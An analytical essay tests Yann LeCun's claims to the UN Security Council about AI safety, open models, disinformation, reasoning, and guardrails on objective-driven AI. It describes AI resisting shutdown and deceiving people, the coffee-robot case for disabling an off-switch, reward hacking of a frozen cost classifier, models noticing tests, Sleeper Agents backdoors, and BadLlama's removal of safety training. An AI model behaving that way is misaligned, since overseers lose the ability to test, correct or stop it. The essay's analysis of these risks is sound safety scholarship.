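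Anthropic judged in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers had much less confidence in the safeguards or the models' training, and called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they were checking its argument more than testing the models.

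LeCun is calm for much the same reason. He said in June that large language models were "intrinsically unsafe" and not really controllable, but that they weren't smart enough for this to matter much. A model that is safe because it is weak stops being safe when it gets stronger, whereas good safeguards might last. LeCun and METR therefore differ mainly over how long models will stay weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk of catastrophe low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. It added that the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

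Two international bodies have reached similar views. At the meeting where LeCun spoke, Guterres had urged governments to set up an independent scientific panel on AI. They did, and its 40 members presented a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, said that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would do as instructed, and that in laboratories such systems had already deceived people and resisted being shut down. Bengio, the other co-chair, said that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks might lead to catastrophe. The 2026 International AI Safety Report again concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but said they were improving in relevant areas. It also warned that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them,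 so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

That warning weakens any argument from "no evidence", just as a smoke alarm's silence is much weaker evidence that there is no fire if the alarm is unreliable. There is still no direct evidence that an existing model could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, so LeCun's sentence is defensible if read narrowly. But there is now evidence of several abilities and behaviors that would contribute to such a risk, including hacking skill and deception, and nobody has good evidence that the next few generations of models will be safe.

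### Are open platforms more secure?

LeCun told the Council that open-source platforms had historically been more secure than proprietary ones. Openness can make ordinary software more secure, because outsiders can look for flaws in the code. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor that somebody had hidden in XZ Utils, a small free program that many Linux systems include. He could do this himself because the code was public, and others quickly removed the backdoor. But the attacker had also exploited the project's openness by spending about two years posing as a helpful volunteer.

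Open models lack much of this advantage, since nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read code. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) demonstrated the problem with a model trained to write safe code if its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. A developer who finds such behavior in an open model can publish a better version, but can't recall copies of the old one that people have already downloaded.

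Users can also remove a model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues reported removing the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. That was more than a year before LeCun presented the Llama family to the Council as a success. The testing and red-teaming he called for are useful, but even a safeguard that passes every test before release can be removed afterward by further training.

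The evidence since then doesn't all go against open models:

- Closed models are far from secure. The misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved the company's own closed models, and some of the attackers used stolen access keys.
- Safeguards on closed models often fail. About 90% of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused in biology.
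- Developers may be able to build open models that resist tampering. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training data, and the model then withstood far more hostile retraining than models with ordinary safeguards. The method can't stop someone from supplying the missing information in a prompt, however.

Closed models have one large advantage. Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing, cut them off and warn other companies and the authorities. Nobody can do this when attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines. The AI Security Institute's hacking test, run with safeguards off, is therefore a fair guide to what an open model of the same strength would do for a criminal. If open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, anyone may be able to download one that hacks about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027.

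According to the French Tech Journal, LeCun compares these fears with email, which brought spam and scams that people then learned to control. Defenders could handle spam slowly because each message did little damage, so it is a poor guide to an attack that does great damage the first time.

Whether open models are more secure, as LeCun claimed, also depends on whose security is at stake, and the Security Council is responsible for everyone's. His claim is strong for a ministry that runs an open model on its own machines, because its documents and its access to the model stay out of foreign hands. Everyone else faces a somewhat greater danger, because the same model is available to people who want to attack them, so the claim is weak in their case.

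### Was the disinformation flood overblown?

Guterres warned the same meeting that convincing fakes could trigger diplomatic crises and incite unrest. LeCun thought such predictions "clearly" overblown, and the evidence of 2024, a year of elections in dozens of countries, mostly supported him:

- Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 27 AI-generated items that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections.
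- Kapoor and Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), judged that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive. People could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.
- Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms. The company had an obvious interest in this finding.

These counts cover only content that somebody noticed, and good fakes are the hardest to notice. Two weeks before the speech, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election because of online manipulation, but the main allegation was of coordinated promotion on TikTok, which doesn't need AI. LeCun was right that the predicted flood of AI fakes hadn't arrived.

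AI has since become better at both persuasion and fakery. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations with the models changed people's political opinions, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a US experiment before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. These participants had agreed to talk politics with a machine, whereas a propagandist would first have to get people's attention, which is often harder.

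Video has become easier to fake as well. In October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked OpenAI's Sora video generator for clips supporting 20 false claims, and Sora produced clips for 16 of them. Models can also do more of a propagandist's work. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, and found it more capable than Opus 5. Ortutay reported that the real users the company caught included state-backed groups spreading propaganda.

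Ressa, who has spent years investigating disinformation in the Philippines, said at the scientific panel's briefing that AI uses the same methods as earlier online propaganda but makes it "faster, cheaper, more personalized". That seems more accurate than describing AI disinformation as a flood. There were already a great many lies before AI, and the number of fakes may matter less than how well a system can tailor an argument to each person.

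LeCun's own case for open models makes the danger of AI being used to mislead people hard to dismiss. If assistants become people's main source of information, as he expects, whoever controls a popular one could mislead its users without any fake content going viral. His remedy, a wide choice of assistants, would help people who compare sources more than those who pick an assistant because it agrees with them.

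### Can AI reason, and does it understand the world?

LeCun told the Council that current systems "cannot really reason or plan". The next day, 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a new rule from a few examples, and 87.5% with much more computing power. GPT-4o, a leading model from earlier that year, had scored 5%. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, o3 solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 did worse on both tests but still far better than GPT-4o.

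The argument that these models only imitated reasoning has become hard to sustain, though LeCun's word "really" leaves room for it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Most of the tasks involve software, and a 27-hour programming job requires some form of planning. In a commercial example from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), a tester used the model to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in under a day, work that would have taken a team of engineers weeks.

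Mathematics provides even clearer evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof about the fastest way to multiply two large tables of numbers, an operation central to scientific computing and AI. For tables with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of human work had reduced this to about n^2.37, and many experts expected the limit to be n². OpenAI's model proved that the limit is n^2.25 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026), an answer that no textbook contained.

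LeCun had partly conceded the point in June. He told the UN audience that language models were smart in only two areas, coding and mathematics, where they could "invent new things a little bit". He reasonably explained that a computer can check automatically whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from the results. "A little bit" looks much too modest after November, but his explanation is still plausible. If it is right, progress should be slower where answers are harder to check.

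Some evidence suggests the boundary is not so sharp. METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Ressa said that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from many fields, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. But those questions have definite answers, so they test knowledge and problem-solving better than they test judgement.

The evidence supports LeCun better on the physical world. He often points out that AI can pass the bar exam, yet nobody has a domestic robot. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, including on slightly changed versions of a question. Errors in visual perception caused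 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. These failures are smaller than LeCun's statement to the Council suggests, but they are in the area he pointed to.

LeCun's claim that AI had "no persistent memory" was too strong, because ChatGPT could already save facts about its users between conversations in 2024, although these saved notes didn't change the model's weights. His remark that AI learns new skills less efficiently than people or animals still seems right, since a language model is trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

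AI's uneven abilities help to explain the evidence on danger. AI helped novices only modestly, if at all, with laboratory work, which requires hands, eyes and practice. Hacking happens entirely inside computers, so a model doesn't need to understand the physical world to shut down a hospital's systems. An attacker's AI can also check immediately whether it has broken in. Hacking is similar to coding and mathematics, the two areas where LeCun agrees that language models are smart.

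## Would superintelligent AI stay under human control, as he said?

LeCun was much too confident that guardrails would make superintelligent machines "do our bidding". He didn't tell the Council how they would do this, but he had a specific design in mind. The system would check its plans against the guardrails before acting, which should make simple rules much harder to break than anything a company teaches an LLM by fine-tuning. However, the guardrails depend on accurate predictions, nobody yet knows how to write them for open-ended tasks, and the first superintelligent system may not use his design.

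### How the design works

LeCun set out the design, which he now calls objective-driven AI, in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It relies on a world model, a learned model that predicts how the state of the world changes after an action. The system plans in a loop:

1. It estimates the current state of the world from its sensors.
2. It proposes a sequence of actions.
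3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, higher for worse states, and adds the numbers up.
5. The system adjusts the actions to lower the total, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has a good plan.
6. It carries out the first action or two, looks at the world again and makes a new plan.

Engineers have controlled machines in roughly this way since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control. The main novelty is that the system learns its world model instead of getting it from an engineer, as Dawid and LeCun explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023).

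The guardrails belong to step 4. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun describes them as fixed terms in the cost, which apply to every predicted state along the way and not just to the last one. His comparison with inviolable laws suggests something stricter, a planner that throws out any plan that breaks a guardrail. In mathematical terms, the strict version is a constrained optimisation:

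choose a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ to minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ)

subject to sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ) for every step t from 0 to n − 1

and gᵢ(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every guardrail i and every t from 1 to n

Here n is the number of steps, sₜ is the state of the world at step t (s₀ is the present), and aₜ is the action at that step. Pred is the world model and C is the cost of a state. The function gᵢ measures how badly a state breaks guardrail i, so a state complies when gᵢ is zero or less.

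Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people and otherwise minimise its travel time. Its world model predicts that a 10-second route will pass 0.2 metres from someone and that a 14-second route will pass at 0.8 metres. The planner takes the 14-second route, however urgent the delivery.

If the guardrail is only a term in the cost function, as in the slides, the robot's choice depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 10 seconds for each metre of shortfall, the fast route scores 10 + 10 × 0.3 = 13, which is lower than the other route's 14, so the robot brushes past the person. With a penalty of 20, the fast route scores 16, so the robot takes the other route. LeCun's laws are therefore inviolable only if engineers build them as true constraints or make the penalties too large for any benefit to outweigh.

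Even a true constraint applies only to predictions. If the person steps sideways and the real gap on the 14-second route is 0.4 metres smaller than predicted, the robot passes 0.4 metres from them and breaks the rule, although its plan satisfied it. If engineers knew that the error never exceeded 0.4 metres, they could require a predicted gap of 0.9 metres. The planner would then reject both routes, and the robot would have to find a longer one or stop. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but not for a system that runs a power grid.

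### Why LeCun trusts it more than an LLM

Companies fine-tune LLMs to refuse dangerous requests, but in June 2026 LeCun called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe", arguing that somebody can always find a prompt that the designers didn't imagine. In his design the guardrail is part of the planning procedure, so no prompt should be able to remove it. According to the United Nations transcript, he also said that the guardrails prevent unsafe behaviour "assuming their world model is accurate", a condition he had not given the Council.

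His Harvard slides also contain a mathematical argument against LLMs. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, that is about 37% for 100 tokens and less than 0.01% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Today's models often catch their own mistakes, and they finish long programming jobs that would be almost impossible if the formula were right. His point about unforeseen prompts has held up much better.

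OpenAI has published cases of its agents misbehaving, but LeCun could answer that those agents are LLMs, which he doesn't consider controllable. In an April lecture, he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

This answer defends his design but weakens his forecast, because his guardrails won't be there if companies reach superintelligence with LLMs or with something built mostly from them. He accepted in June that people who expect LLMs to reach human level "might be entitled to be worried". He doesn't expect it himself, and at Brown he called the industry's bet on it "complete BS". But the industry has put hundreds of billions of dollars into that bet, and LLMs have already gone well beyond the limits he described in 2024.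 He gave the Council a prediction about superintelligence in general, but he had grounds only for a prediction about a particular kind of system.

LeCun's support for open models creates another difficulty, because people who download a system could delete its guardrails, just as they can already remove an open model's safeguards. In his slides, he proposes that developers share guardrails and that the "Good Guys' AI police" deal with anyone who misuses a powerful system. That may work, but it would depend on some AI systems defeating others, which is very different from a law that no machine can break.

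### Can anyone write the guardrails?

"Do not harm the patient" is much harder to turn into a formula than a distance from a person, which is easy to measure. Surgery and chemotherapy both do harm, and a doctor has to judge whether the benefit is worth it. A superintelligent assistant would need rules that require this kind of judgment for almost everything it did.

In a July 2025 interview, which Digital Watch transcribed in *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said that designing safe objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. He said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, pointed out that governments regulate aviation far more heavily than AI. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also needs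 testing and official approval, but accepted that chatbots don't. Aviation also became safe partly because people learned from crashes, which is a reason to expect safe AI eventually, provided that no early accident is too big to recover from.

The most detailed criticism of the 2022 paper comes from Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on this problem. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), he focuses on the "intrinsic cost", the fixed part of the cost module. LeCun suggested that it could make a system empathetic by giving a low cost to joy in nearby people and a high cost to their pain. Byrnes guesses that engineers might do this by paying people to label video frames for joy, praise and pain, training a classifier on the labels, and freezing it inside the machine.

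A planner could then get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, since they would thank it. It might also find strange video textures that the classifier mislabels as great joy. Byrnes acknowledges that LeCun may have meant something else, since he gave so little detail. Engineers could also add guardrails against restraints and heroin. But the planner would still search for the best score among the plans they hadn't thought to forbid, and a more capable planner would find more of those plans.

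### Why planning can magnify errors

A small error rate in the world model can become a large one in the plans. For example, the warehouse robot might consider 1,000 routes, all of which would actually pass 0.3 metres from someone. If the world model overestimates the gap by 0.2 metres or more for 1% of them, the planner correctly rejects about 990 routes and then picks one of the ten or so that wrongly appear to comply. The chosen route is certain to break the rule, even though the world model was accurate enough for 99% of the routes.

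LeCun's Harvard slides list "Planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems still to solve. A planner can avoid plans whose predicted outcomes are too uncertain, but this works only if the world model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. Reliable estimates are hardest to get in unfamiliar situations, and a superintelligent system that invents new technology would create many such situations.

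Two features of the 2022 design would also let actions escape the guardrails. Planning is slow, so LeCun proposes that the system should turn practised skills into quick reactions, as people do when they learn to drive. In this mode the system uses neither the world model nor the cost module, so nothing checks an action before it happens. Another module can change the weight of each part of the intrinsic cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* places "hard-coded behavioral constraints" in the intrinsic cost, and even a fixed constraint has almost no effect if its weight is near zero. Engineers could probably solve both problems by checking the quick reactions too and keeping the guardrails' weights constant.

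Omissions from the world model are harder to deal with. LeCun wants the model to predict an abstract summary of the world, because nobody can predict every detail. But a guardrail can protect only what is in the summary. If a robot has learned to ignore everything except boxes and shelves, a rule about people won't protect someone kneeling behind a box.

### Would it let people correct it?

Most of these errors would be tolerable if people could always switch off or repair a faulty system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that a capable machine may have a reason to stop them from doing so. He debated the point with LeCun on Facebook in 2019, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the exchange.

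Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If fetching the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

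LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a safeguard, and compared doing so to building a car without brakes. He is right in Russell's example. If the designers add a penalty k for pressing the button, the robot leaves it alone whenever k is greater than p, the probability of a shutdown. If that probability is 1%, a penalty of 0.02 is enough. But the designers need to know about the button, and a superintelligent system could find ways to avoid a shutdown that they had never considered.

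LeCun also said that designers could add new terms to the objective when problems appeared, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Facebook's software couldn't resist the change, but a superintelligent planner might. A new objective would make the old one less likely to be met, so, as with the coffee robot, preventing the change would serve the planner's current objective. This is harder for LeCun to answer because his own paper says the intrinsic cost must not be open to external modification, to stop the system drifting towards bad behaviour. That rule would protect a mistaken objective as well as a good one. He could allow people to retrain the other, learned part of the cost, as he suggested in 2019, but they would still need the system to cooperate.

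LeCun also replied that a robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that a specialised machine built to neutralise a rogue one would always win if it had similar computing power. The first reply works for errands but not for a job that never ends, such as running a power plant. He gave no evidence for the second, and Bengio, who moderated the debate, noted that the defending machines might also be misaligned.

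Russell prefers machines that are uncertain about what people want and so avoid changing things whose value is unclear. Bengio liked this approach. He suspected that LeCun would accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell wouldn't, given what was at stake. That explains part of the disagreement, but LeCun has never shown how anyone could reach 99.9%.

### Bengio's case to the Council

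On 24 September 2025, nine months after LeCun's speech, Bengio put the opposing case to the Council by video. According to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, he said AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, but scientists still couldn't guarantee it would act safely. He listed loss of human control among the main risks, along with malicious use and a dangerous concentration of power. He asked for substantial government oversight and control, and for much more research on trustworthy AI.

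The members disagreed on how to respond. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, borrowed Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub, and said it might grow into a predator or a beloved companion. The US representative rejected centralised international control of AI and called a fixation on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress.

Bengio and LeCun agree on more than their speeches suggest. LeCun told the July interviewer that human-level AI might arrive within a decade but would probably take longer. He also said that safe guardrails were an unsolved problem, much as Bengio told the Council. LeCun expects a solution in time because he thinks progress will be gradual, with machines as clever as a rat or a cat long before any as clever as a person. Engineers could then learn from small failures. This is a reasonable hope, but governments can't rely on it, because LLMs have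 become very good at mathematics and hacking without first understanding the physical world as well as a cat does.

### What people have built and tested

LeCun is now trying to build the design at AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta. It had raised more than $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University. He told the UN audience in June that he hoped to model complicated systems such as chemical plants, jet engines and patients, so that an AI could plan how to run a factory or treat a disease. He presented no test results and said it would become clear in "a few months, a few years" whether the approach worked.

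Parts of LeCun's proposed design already work on a small scale. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, it planned the movements of robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is good evidence that a machine can plan with a learned world model, but the researchers measured success at the task, not obedience to safety rules.

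Other researchers have tested rules much like LeCun's guardrails. In *SafeDreamer* (2023), Huang and colleagues trained simulated robots to plan with a learned world model while keeping predicted safety violations within a limit. The robots learned to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with almost no violations. The basic mechanism can therefore work, at least when a simulator can measure every violation and the robot can practise many times.

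A test of LeCun's promise to the Council would have to be much harder. The planner would need to be better at finding loopholes than the people who wrote its guardrails. The testers would have to judge the planner by what happened rather than by what its world model predicted, and try to switch it off halfway through a task.
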